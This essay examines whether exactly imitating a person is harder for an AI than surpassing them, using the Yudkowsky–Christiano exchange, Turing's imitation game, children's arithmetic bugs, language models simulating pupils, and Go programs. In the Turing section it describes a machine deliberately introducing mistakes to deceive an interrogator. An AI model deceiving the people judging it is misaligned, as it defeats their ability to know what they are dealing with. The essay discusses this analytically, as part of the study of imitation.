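# Is exact imitation of a human harder for an AI than surpassing human ability?

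## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An AI exactly imitates a person when its behaviour matches theirs, errors included. It surpasses the person when it scores higher on a measure of skill, by whatever method. For example, a chess program surpasses a club player if it beats her every time, and imitates her if it plays the moves she would have played, including her blunders. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that exact imitation is harder than surpassing. Most people would guess the opposite, because an apprentice learns to copy a master before outdoing him.

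He did so in a written exchange with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on AI safety (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). They were discussing capability amplification, Christiano's proposal for building a strong AI in rounds. In each round, a person works on questions with help from copies of the current model, and the developers then train a new model to imitate the person and the helpers together.

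Yudkowsky saw one great attraction in exact imitation, since an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. But he worried about how hard such a copy would be to make. He wrote that it seemed obvious to him that "in general exact imitation is a bigger ask than superior capability". He gave two analogies. He thought it harder to build a Go program whose play a scholar could not tell from that of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, than to build one that beats Shusaku in a match. He also noted that a human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper.

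Christiano answered that he totally agreed, and that his proposal therefore could not rely on perfect imitation. The two still disagreed about whether an imperfect copy would be safe. Since they agreed on the claim itself, neither tested it.

### Two arguments in one

The Go analogy and the calculator analogy support the claim for different reasons. In Go, imitation is harder because its target is narrower. Eli, a reader who posted notes on the exchange, argued that there are many ways to be as skilled as someone but few, perhaps only one, to be indistinguishable from them. A program can beat Shusaku with an opening he never played and an endgame he would have found ugly, but to pass for him it has to prefer the moves he preferred, even when others are just as good.

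A commenter on *just imitate humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the same argument about people in general. The post suggested recording people at a computer and training an AI to respond as they do. The commenter argued that, among all possible programs, those that imitate humans accurately enough to be safe form a much smaller region than those with human-level intelligence.

That is probably true, but the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. A photocopier cannot write a word, yet it can reproduce every stroke of a handwritten page because it has the original to copy. Producing a page the writer has not written yet is harder, and how hard depends on how much the existing pages reveal about the writer. The narrow-target argument therefore depends on the information available to the imitator. It is strong when the imitator must act in situations that the record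 of the person does not cover, and has little force when the record covers nearly everything.

In the calculator analogy, Yudkowsky argued that a person imitating the calculator needs all of its abilities on top of their own. This report calls that the containment argument, because the imitator's abilities must contain those of the original. He applied it to the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought a machine that passed a strong version of the test would probably have to be smarter than any human on Earth, because it would have human abilities in addition to its own. He added that the machine needs only the abilities a person can display during the test. This qualification matters because a person can display very few abilities in five minutes of small talk.

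Either argument can apply without the other. An imitator of someone reciting a long list of random digits from memory has a very narrow target but needs almost no ability. The target is wide for a program that can pass as any Go professional it likes, but the program still needs professional strength to succeed.

### Three standards of imitation

Yudkowsky used "exact" in more than one sense. His Go scholar and his Turing test both involve a judge, a person or program that tries to tell the imitation from the original. Elsewhere in the exchange he asked for more, a copy without even the differences that no human inspector would notice.

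An imitation of a person can meet three different standards. It can produce the same output as the person, such as the same move or sentence on the same occasion. It can have the same distribution, producing each possible output with the same probability as the person would in that situation. Or it can be undetectable by a given judge. An imitation that matches the distribution is undetectable by every judge, however many samples the judge collects, because there is no difference to find. Fooling one judge guarantees much less, since a novice may accept a Go game as Shusaku's that a scholar would reject by the tenth move.

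All three standards appear in a small example from Christiano's *Against mimicry*, which criticises AIs that merely predict what their user would do and then do it. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot is clumsier and needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can drop them almost exactly as the person does. Christiano pointed out that the robot's best imitation of the person is therefore to fail every time.

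He is right by each standard. A robot that always fails does the same thing as the person in 5% of trials, and a robot that stacks slowly never does. The usual measure for distributions is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which gives the distance between two distributions in bits and depends on which one is the reference. Averaged over what the robot does, the divergence is about 4.3 bits for constant failure but infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. Averaged over what the person does, it is infinite for both robots, since neither ever succeeds in 3 seconds. A judge can identify the robot from one slow stack but cannot be quite sure after seeing a single collapse.

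The person wanted the blocks stacked slowly, but never stacks them that way. A machine that imitates a person almost exactly can therefore be far less skilled than the person. The example also conflicts with the usual picture of a machine that can do everything a person can and more. Christiano noted in the same essay that a machine may be superhuman in many respects and still be unable to match people in others.

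### A player with three moves

People do not always do the same thing in the same situation, and this affects the three standards very differently. Suppose a player in a certain position chooses move A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1, and an imitator knows these numbers exactly.

If the imitator always guesses A, it matches the player 60% of the time. If it copies her distribution perfectly, picking A, B and C at random with her own probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it matches her only 46% of the time, because the probability that both make the same choice is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. The player herself, brought back to the same position with no memory of it, would also repeat her earlier choice 46% of the time.

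| Imitator | Matches the player's move | Chance of playing A ten times in ten such positions |
|---|---|---|
| Always plays A | 60% | 100% |
| Copies her distribution | 46% | 0.6% |
| Picks at random among the three | 33% | 0.002% |
| The player herself, on a second try | 46% | 0.6% |

The imitator that always plays A is the best by the standard of same output, but it fails by the standard of a judge, because ten positions of this kind are enough to reveal that a player never varies. Researchers often score imitators of game players by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the program's first choice is the move the human played. A program can score well on this measure without behaving like a person.

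The same example shows why no predictor can reach 100%. Without further information about the player, a predictor can score at most 60%, however intelligent it is. This limit is called the noise ceiling. It is the best score any predictor could reach, given that people do not always act the same way in the same situation.

One can also express the ceiling in bits. A predictor that states probabilities in place of a single guess pays a penalty on each move equal to the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened. The lowest average penalty anyone can achieve is the entropy of the player's choices:

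0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.3 bits.

A predictor that gives each move one chance in three scores about 1.58 bits per move. Complete knowledge of the player's habits would lower that score by less than 0.3 bits. The difference is exactly the KL divergence between her distribution and the uniform one, averaged over what she does. A score of 1.35 bits is therefore nearly as good as possible, even though it is well above zero.

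The ceiling depends on what information the predictor has. If the player switches to move B late in the evening and the program has access to a clock, it can predict some of what looked like noise, and the ceiling rises. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar distinction in reply to Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a post on what language models learn by predicting text. Kulveit divided a person's errors into systematic ones, which a model can learn, and random ones, which he compared to lottery numbers.

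Yudkowsky had made a related concession in 2018, when he said that any exact human output, even a text message, is very improbable. If exact imitation means producing the same output every time, it is harder than surpassing human ability, but only because nobody can do it, including the person being imitated. The claim is worth testing only if exact imitation means matching the person's distribution of outputs or satisfying a specified judge.

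### What "harder" can mean

Yudkowsky's "bigger ask" could mean that an imitator needs more ability, because it has to do more things or more difficult ones. It could also mean that an imitator needs more computing, either to produce it or to run it. The commenter under *just imitate humans* who called human imitation a small target expected it to need much more computing during design and training than human-level intelligence would, but was unsure about the computing needed to run it. There is some reason to expect imitation to need more at both stages, since an imitator has to get right every quirk that the judge might notice, while a program that only has to win can ignore whatever does not affect the result.

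Exact imitation could also be harder because it needs more data. A program can become strong at a game by playing against itself, without any human examples, but self-play can't reveal which of two equally good moves a particular player preferred. Another commenter in the same discussion applied this point to goals in general, arguing that it takes few observations to see that people try to solve problems but very many to pin down everything they care about.

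Finally, "harder" could mean achieved later, so that machines surpass people in a field before they can imitate them. This version of the claim is the easiest to check, but it is the weakest evidence about the others, because a feat may come late when few people have attempted it. Laboratories have tried to build champions far more often than convincing mediocre players.

A task's difficulty also depends on the degree of success required. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Christiano imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games has done nothing remarkable.

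The 2018 claim can lead to the same mistake. Exact imitation requires a perfect performance, while surpassing someone only requires doing better than they do. Almost any perfect performance is harder than almost any good one, so a fair comparison is between surpassing a given person and imitating that person well enough to satisfy a given judge.

### What follows by logic alone

Part of the claim needs no evidence. If a machine imitates a person perfectly, meaning that its behavior has the same distribution as theirs, then it can do whatever the person can be seen to do in the situations the imitation covers. But a machine that surpasses a person can't necessarily imitate them. A program that beats Shusaku at Go may share none of his habits, and its wins don't show whether it could lose the way he lost.

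This asymmetry gives the claim much of its appeal, but it does not show that perfect imitation includes surpassing the person as a smaller task. A perfect imitator makes the same mistakes at the same rate as the person, so while it is imitating, it gets the same score. Surpassing the person requires a higher score, which the imitator could reach only with some addition, such as running ten times faster in a timed contest.

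Getting from "as able as the person" to Yudkowsky's "smarter than any human" requires the further premise that the imitator is a different kind of mind and models the person from outside. This holds for a human imitating a calculator with pencil and paper, who has many abilities the calculator lacks, including understanding what a calculator would do. It also holds for the actress in Yudkowsky's 2023 post, who knows you well enough to play you with the right errors without being prone to them herself. Where the premise fails, the phrase "in addition to its own" adds no further abilities.

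Exact imitation is possible, in principle, without any superiority, and the clearest case is a duplicate of the person's brain. Suppose someone copied a brain in full working detail and ran the copy on a computer at ordinary speed. In the same situation, the copy would act with the same probabilities as the original, and no judge could tell the two apart by their behaviour, at least until their experiences had diverged. A copy of the three-move player would still match that player's moves only 46% of the time. The copy would be exactly as clever as the person, since it would need no theory of the person and no ability that the person lacks.

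*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes this difference as one between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model that learns from one person's diary may write convincingly in the diarist's style and voice the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the actual memory or report that there was none. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

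Nobody is close to duplicating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Scientists have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains, but no method can yet record more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing individual neurons and spikes. Some simulations approach the size of a human brain, but their neurons are much simplified. Copying a brain is therefore far harder than outperforming its owner at most tasks, if difficulty is measured by the computing and data required or by which is achieved first. Copying requires nothing extra only in terms of ability.

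Existing imitators learned from behaviour, like the model with the diary, and whether they meet Yudkowsky's premise is open. One commenter under *just imitate humans* thought they would come to meet it. Training could improve a half-accurate imitator by making it more like a human, or by making it smart enough to work out what a human would do and act it out, and the commenter found the second more likely. Kulveit's remarks on error point the other way. He held that the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to emulate the process that led to it, and a model that did this would make the mistake much as the person does. Both men were reasoning about what training would favour, without measurements.

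## Arithmetic: a person imitating a calculator and a machine imitating a pupil

Arithmetic is the simplest test of the containment argument, because nobody disputes the right answers and machines surpassed people at it long ago. In Yudkowsky's calculator analogy, the person fails only because they lack pencil and paper, which raises the question of what the paper would provide.

### What paper and time supply

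In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) explained digital computers by comparing them with a human clerk who follows fixed rules from a book and has unlimited paper, which serves as memory. A clerk with the calculator's rules can therefore do any sum the calculator can, given enough time.

Turing mentioned multiplying 3,540,675,445 by 7,076,345,687, which takes 100 single-digit multiplications and roughly as many additions by hand. A careful person who made a mistake in one step in a thousand would get the right answer about 82% of the time over 200 steps. If the person repeated the calculation until two answers agreed, which would take about two and a half attempts on average, the final answer would almost always be right, because two separate mistakes rarely produce the same wrong number.

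A person imitating a calculator can use paper to make up for a weak memory and extra time to make up for carelessness, but has no way to make up for slowness. A judge who saw only the answers could not tell the two apart, but a judge who timed them could do so after one sum. The person lacks resources such as speed, which extra intelligence does little to replace. This supports part of Yudkowsky's claim, since it shows that being smarter than something is not enough to imitate it. It does not support the idea that an imitator must be smarter than the original, because the person only has to follow rules.

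The calculator is also unusually easy to imitate, because everyone knows its rules and it always gives the same answer to the same sum. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer and kept its rules to himself. Given a sixteen-digit number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. The program used only 1,000 units of storage, so it was far simpler than a person, yet paper and extra time would not help an imitator who did not know its rules.

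### Turing's wrong sum

When Turing proposed his imitation game, now called the Turing test, he wrote that a man pretending to be the machine would do badly because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. He also considered the objection that an interrogator could set some sums and recognise a machine pretending to be a man by its "deadly accuracy". Turing replied that a machine built for the game would not try to get the sums right, but would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

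Turing's sample dialogue contains an arithmetic mistake. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after a pause of about 30 seconds the answer given is 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* argues that a mathematician of his ability is unlikely to have left it there by accident.

The error is believable because only the hundreds digit is wrong, as it would be if someone had forgotten to carry the 1 from the tens column. The answer 98,311 would also have been wrong, but much less like a human mistake. Turing remarked that a fault in the machine would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake.

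Turing also described a case where random errors would be enough. A differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would give for π. But it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would find the two machines very hard to tell apart. The computer would match the distribution of the analyser's answers without matching each answer. This works because the analyser's errors scatter around the right answer, which children's errors often don't do.

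### Mistakes with a rule behind them

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, described a boy who, whenever a column added up to ten or more, wrote down the 1 he should have carried and dropped the other digit. He added 2,975 and 1,828 and got 3,191 instead of 4,803. His teacher believed for much of a school year that his errors were random, and the researchers also thought him erratic until they found the rule. They concluded that pupils are very good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones, and that working out what is wrong with a pupil's method is much harder than doing the sum.

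John Seely Brown and Richard Burton developed this idea in a 1978 paper, and their group used computer programs to diagnose thousands of pupils' tests. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, called such a systematic error a bug. Someone who knows a pupil's bug can predict which problems the pupil will get wrong and which digits the pupil will write. Brown and VanLehn distinguished bugs from slips, where people do something they did not intend, and attributed a bug to a pupil only if it accounted for the answers on an entire test. By that standard Turing's wrong sum looks like a slip, because whoever added the numbers remembered the carry from the units column but forgot the carry from the tens.

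The best-known subtraction bug is taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column. A pupil with this bug gets 52 − 38 = 26 instead of 14, because 8 − 2 is 6 and 5 − 3 is 2. The table compares this bug with two others.

| Method | 52 − 38 | 75 − 32 | 325 − 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 14 | 43 | 251 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 26 | 43 | 351 |
| Borrows ten but leaves the next column unchanged | 24 | 43 | 351 |
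| Writes 0 wherever a borrow is needed | 20 | 43 | 301 |

All of these pupils get 75 − 32 right, since it needs no borrowing. On a test of ten sums, six of which need borrowing, the pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column will miss exactly those six. A machine that gives wrong answers at random 60% of the time would miss the same six only about once in 800 tests, and its wrong answers would also have to match the pupil's, so any teacher who looked at the whole test would notice the difference.

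An imitator also needs enough evidence to identify the bug. Two of the methods in the table give 351 for 325 − 74, so the imitator needs a problem like 52 − 38 to tell them apart.

Brown and VanLehn wanted to explain why children have these bugs and not others. They proposed that a pupil who is missing a step in a procedure gets stuck and then improvises. For example, a pupil who has never learned to borrow may respond to 2 − 8 by swapping the digits, writing 0, or giving up on the problem. A good theory also had to avoid generating star-bugs, their term for procedures so absurd that no expert expects to see them in a child, such as doing the units column and ignoring the rest. A machine that chose its mistakes without such a theory could easily produce a star-bug.

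Once someone has identified a bug, imitating it takes a few lines of code. The program needs less arithmetic than a correct one, because it never has to borrow. But not all errors are bugs. In *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, Michael Orey and John Burton (1992) noted that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors had failed on about half of the children they analysed. Some of these children may have had uncatalogued bugs, and others may have switched between methods or made slips. Better diagnosis would help with the uncatalogued bugs, but it cannot predict every slip.

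### Language models in the role of a pupil

Researchers now use language models as simulated pupils to train teachers and test tutoring software. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the term "competence paradox" for the problem that developers train a model to be broadly capable, then ask it to behave like someone who knows only part of the subject. They argued that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned. A faithful simulation would have to apply a misconception wherever it is relevant throughout a conversation and otherwise perform at the pupil's level.

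Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good*, examined conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils. One pupil, a third-grader called Raphael, subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and so had worked out that 325 − 74 = 351. Under its instructions, the model playing him had to keep using this method even if the teacher tried to teach borrowing. The researchers studied 130 transcripts from three school tasks, which they chose because human annotators had found at least one departure from the pupil's profile in each. The transcripts therefore show ways in which models fail, but not how often models fail in general.

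In 67% of the departures in the subtraction task, the model used knowledge that Raphael lacked. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, the model answered 295, but Raphael should have said 315. In another 12%, the model was too aware of its own thinking, as when it told the teacher that it had gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time.

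Xu and colleagues then put the same questions to five model configurations. GPT-5.3-chat, the model that had played Raphael, broke his profile again in 62% of attempts when it saw only the question, and in 70% to 90% when it also saw a conversation leading up to it. Some of that rise is expected, because the cases came from conversations that had already led this model to break the profile. More capable models generally kept to the profile better. Higher reasoning effort did not help GPT-5.5, and made it slightly worse in conversations.

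*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) reports that capability had the opposite effect in a reading test. Real pupils averaged 69%, while models told to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader scored almost perfectly. Random guessing matched the pupils' score distribution better than any leading model did, and more capable models matched it worse. The difference in instructions probably explains the conflicting results. The instructions for Raphael included a precise rule, which stronger models are better at following. The reading prompt mentioned only that the pupil might not always answer correctly, so the model had to work out which questions a child would miss.

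Simulated pupils can also be unconvincing in ways other than their arithmetic. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which teachers found the models too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language.

Models do better when they imitate pupils in general and the judge sees one error at a time. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and Mohammadi, 2026), experts assessed programming errors without knowing whether a student or a model had made them (N = 401). The researchers concluded that the two kinds of error were functionally indistinguishable, although the models' errors were less like students' on problems that students found harder. Turing's machine did something similar with its one wrong sum. Imitating Raphael is harder because every answer has to fit the same child.

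### Predicting a pupil and becoming one

A model that fails to play Raphael may not know what he would write, or may know and write something else. Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) tested this knowledge directly in *MalruleLib*. They turned 101 documented misconceptions into programs, showed models one mistake by a simulated pupil, and asked them to predict the same pupil's answer to a differently worded problem. For example, a pupil who believes that √(a² + b²) equals a + b evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13. This pupil would then say that someone who walks 8 blocks east and 3 north ends up 11 blocks from the start in a straight line, when the true distance is about 8.5.

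Across nine models, accuracy was 66% at solving problems correctly and 40% at predicting the pupil's answer to a reworded problem. Three of the larger models scored 49% on the prediction task, and 48% when the researchers described the misconception to them in words. The models often failed to apply a rule they had been told, so working out the rule was not the main obstacle. The largest of them had 120 billion parameters, and stronger models would probably score higher.

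Training can narrow the gap. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) had a model propose a wrong answer to a question, infer a misconception that would explain it, and then solve the question as a pupil with that misconception. Examples where this produced the same wrong answer could be given more weight in training. The method improved accuracy at simulating children's errors by up to 9% without using any real examples of them.

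*HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a learner's record and asks it to predict, in the third person, what that learner will do next, instead of telling it to act as a weak student. The model states what the learner knows and where the learner is likely to go wrong, and fixed rules turn the prediction into limits on the answer. One question asked for the average speed of a student who walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. Three versions of the model that played the role of a student all gave the correct answer, 12. HACHIMI-II predicted that the learner would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, and the real learner did get the question wrong.

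In two sets of real tutoring conversations, the role-playing versions made no error on 82% to 93% of the turns where the real learner had made one. Counting only errors with the same type, location and cause, HACHIMI-II reproduced 32% of the learners' errors in one set and 57% in the other, while the best role-playing version reproduced 17% and 11%. On a Brazilian national science exam, the weakest third of students got 22% of questions right. Role-playing models imitating these students got 78% to 83% right, and HACHIMI-II got 15%.

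HACHIMI-II is still far from exact imitation. On a set of third-grade mathematics questions, it matched the real pupil on whether the answer was right or wrong about 75% of the time. The pupils got 83% right, so a program that solved every problem correctly would have matched them 83% of the time. That program would be a very poor imitation of a child, because it would never make a mistake, while HACHIMI-II's average score was within half a percentage point of the pupils'. As with the player who has three moves, the program that best predicts each answer is not the one that best imitates the person.

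Jiang and colleagues argued that a model needs the correct solution to predict where a learner will depart from it. If they are right, their imitator needs the correct method as well as the pupil's, as the containment argument predicts. But it needs the correct method only to find the pupil's rule. A short program that always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger reproduces Raphael's written subtractions perfectly, even though it cannot borrow.

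Song, Guo and Lin (2026) tried to turn a language model into a novice by removing some of its knowledge (*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*). As they removed more, its answers became less accurate, and its errors developed from partial misconceptions into persistent misunderstandings. They took this as a sign that they had disrupted its concepts rather than just added noise. Teaching it the material again, by retraining or through conversation with a coach model, restored some of the lost knowledge. The procedure resembles the first stage of Brown and VanLehn's theory, in which a pupil is missing a step. A child then fills the gap by swapping the digits or writing 0, but a model with the same gap might fill it differently.

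## Go: beating Shusaku and playing like him

Yudkowsky's other analogy comes from Go, in which a strong player often has several good moves to choose from. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. Honinbo Shusaku (1829–1862) won all nineteen of his castle games, the official games that Japan's leading players played before the shogun. According to GoBase's *Kuwahara Shusaku*, someone once asked him the result of a game, and he replied only that he had played Black, the colour that moves first.

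Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, compared beating Shusaku with passing for him in front of a scholar. Judging by their results against modern professionals, programs have been able to beat Shusaku for about ten years, but nobody seems to have tried to make one that could pass for him.

### Strength without likeness

Go programs loosely imitated humans before they surpassed them. In *KataGo v1.15.x*, a release announcement for the open-source program KataGo, its developer recalled that programs imitating human moves had reached the level of a good amateur well before AlphaGo. DeepMind also began with imitation when it built AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It trained a network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved the network through games against itself. It combined this network with a search through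 possible continuations and a second network that estimated who would win.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. It started from random play. In each position, its network gave every possible move a probability, and a search guided by those probabilities ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The search usually found better moves than the network had proposed, and the program played those. Training then adjusted the network to propose the moves the search had found and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search better, and the process repeated.

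The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in amateur games from an online server. They then measured how often each network's move matched the professional's in professional games.

| Network | Learned from | Matched the professional's move | Strength when combined with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained | Amateur games | 54.3% | Lost to the self-play program within the first day of that program's training |
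| Self-play, smaller | 4.9 million games against itself | 49.0% | Beat the AlphaGo that had defeated Lee, 100–0 |
| Self-play, larger | 29 million games against itself | 51.3% | Beat AlphaGo Master, 89–11 |

AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. The weakest player in the table was thus the best at predicting professionals' moves. Silver and colleagues suggested that self-play may have led to a different kind of strategy from human play. The smaller self-play network was nevertheless better at predicting who would win professional games, with an average squared error of 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network.

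The gap in move-matching is small given the difference in strength. A program trained without human games chose the professional's move about half the time, presumably because many positions have one clearly best move. The larger and stronger self-play network also matched professionals more often than the smaller one, so playing strength accounts for some of the ability to imitate professionals. The human-trained network, however, learned from amateurs, so 54.3% probably understates how well such a network could predict professionals.

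A judge could still quickly tell the self-play program from a professional. A professional who plays 100 moves in a game will match the smaller self-play network's first choice about 49 times, give or take 5. A player that always made the network's first choice would match it 100 times, so a judge with a copy of the network would need only one game. A scholar could probably tell them apart without the network, because AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals commonly play but came to prefer variations they hadn't known.

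Go programs are still stronger than the best humans. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, won a match against KataGo 2–1, but he started each game with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *Go Lives*, said that in the second game KataGo entered a famously complicated corner sequence that would be very hard for anyone meeting it for the first time. Shin, he said, had learned the answers from KataGo and memorised them. The program has no information about what its opponent may have studied. If Morse's account is right, a program can be stronger than every human player and still misjudge what a human will do next.

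### Imitating a rank or a year

The nearest thing to Yudkowsky's second task is a network that KataGo's developer released in July 2024, trained on a large number of human games. A user can set it to imitate a particular rank, from 20 kyu for a beginner to 9 dan for the strongest amateurs. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, it can also predict professional games by historical year, going back to 1800. Its predictions reflect changes in fashion. For example, the developer noted that its predictions for one opening move, an early corner invasion, shift sharply between 2017 and 2018, when professionals were beginning to learn from self-play programs.

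When the year is set to 1850, the network predicts what a professional of that year would play, which is a blend of the styles of Shusaku, his teacher Shuwa and their rivals. Few professionals were active then, so Shusaku's games may make up a fair share of the records for those years, and the blend may be closer to him than the 2022 setting is to any living player. A scholar might accept a game by this network as a product of the period but would have no particular reason to attribute it to Shusaku.

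The network also chooses its moves without looking ahead. KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, compare the network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" and warn that they will be less accurate for strong players, who read ahead. This is an example of the containment argument, because imitating a master requires calculating as the master did.

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, measured the network's accuracy. Set to the right rank, it matched 40.0% of the moves of 16-kyu players and 56.3% of those of 9-dan players. On professional games, it matched 55.5% of moves from 2012 and 56.6% from 2022. They did not test the nineteenth-century settings, so these figures are weak evidence of its accuracy for Shusaku's time.

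They also reported the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the moves actually played. It was 0.247 for the 9-dan players and 0.098 for the 16-kyu players, or penalties of about 2.0 and 3.4 bits per move. Nobody knows how much of that penalty comes from randomness in how people choose moves.

Two further results show that the network had not reached the noise ceiling. First, blending its predictions with those of KataGo's self-play network raised its accuracy on the 2022 professional games from 56.6% to 58.6%. Second, Hsueh and Ikeda noticed that people, especially weaker players, tend to play near the opponent's last move, while the network's moves were more scattered. Unlike similar networks for chess, it does not take the last few positions as input, which probably explains the difference. In one game between 1-kyu players, White answered a stone by playing right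 next to it. The network had given that reply a probability of 0.077, compared with 0.720 for a move elsewhere that broke through Black's stones. When Hsueh and Ikeda used a simple formula to increase the probability of nearby moves, accuracy rose by 6.8 percentage points for 16-kyu players and by 1.5 points for 9-dan players. The formula improved the imitation by using the location of the last move, which the network had lacked, and added no skill at Go.

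Hsueh and Ikeda also had the network play against older programs of known rank. Set to 8 kyu, it played GNU Go, which is at about that level. It won 82.5% of the games when it always played its most probable move, and 28% when it picked moves at random according to its probabilities. Always playing the most probable move works like a majority vote. If six players in ten find the winning move and four choose a losing one, a program that follows the majority always plays the winning move, so it outplays the people it learned from.

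The second result shows that the copied distribution was not exact. A perfect copy of 8-kyu players should win about half its games against the equally ranked GNU Go, assuming that GNU Go's rank is right. The researchers suspected that the network sometimes picked a terrible move from which it could not recover. Raising each probability to a power between 1.05 and 1.2, which makes the likely moves a little likelier, brought the win rate close to half. That gives the program the right strength, but it could still play in an unhuman style.

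In *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, Chen, Shih and Wu (2025) started with a strong searching program and made it play at a chosen rank. They trained a network to score the strength of individual moves, using 495,000 games by amateurs in eleven rank groups, and changed the search to avoid moves whose scores were far from the target rank's. The resulting player matched human moves 51.33% of the time, compared with 42.56% for the best earlier method. KataGo's human network matched between 47% and 56% of moves over roughly the same ranks. The test games differed, but neither approach seems to be far ahead.

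Programs have also become better judges. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) combined those strength scores with the predictions of KataGo's human network at ten different ranks to decide which of the eleven groups a player belonged to. The method was right 37.5% of the time after one game, 80% after ten and 92% after twenty. Surprisingly, considering how unlikely a player's moves would be for a 1-dan helped it separate 8-dan from 9-dan players. An imitator of Shusaku would therefore have to match his strength to survive a series of games against such a judge. A harder test would be whether the judge could distinguish the imitator from other masters of equal strength. That test is reasonable because programs have learned to recognise individual chess players by their moves.

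### What Shusaku's games can reveal

GoBase lists 890 games under Shusaku's name, and some may be duplicates. Chen, Shih and Wu used 45,000 games for each rank, about fifty times as many. Facebook AI Research (2019) published its program's analysis of an archive of professional games going back to the eighteenth century. Even that archive contained only 87,000 games, fewer than Chen, Shih and Wu used for two ranks.

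Shusaku's games also vary. He played from boyhood until his death at 33, so the records show him developing. In his day White got no points to make up for moving second, so he had a lead to protect as Black and had to catch up as White. An imitator needs to learn both ways of playing. In *Thoughts on Honinbo Shusaku* (2019), a forum discussion, one user counted only 72 games in a large database in which he took White on these terms. He also played some opponents many times. American Go E-Journal's *Shusaku Number, Corrected* (2011) lists 38 surviving games between him and Shuho, a younger player of the same school. The earliest dates from 1850, when Shuho was twelve.

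Suppose two moves are equally good, and Shusaku chose the first 60% of the time while other masters of his day chose it 50% of the time. If the choice came up in every game, we could use a record of 890 games to estimate his rate to within about 3 percentage points, which is enough to tell him from the others. If it came up once in twenty games, we would have only about 44 examples, and the margin of about 14 points would be too wide to tell them apart.

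After the opening, almost every position in Shusaku's surviving games occurs only once. A learner sees the one move he played there and cannot tell whether he would always have played it or only four times in ten. It has to assume that he treated similar positions alike, and it must learn from other players which positions count as similar. Many different distributions over moves would fit the surviving games equally well, so no learner, however intelligent, could identify his from them.

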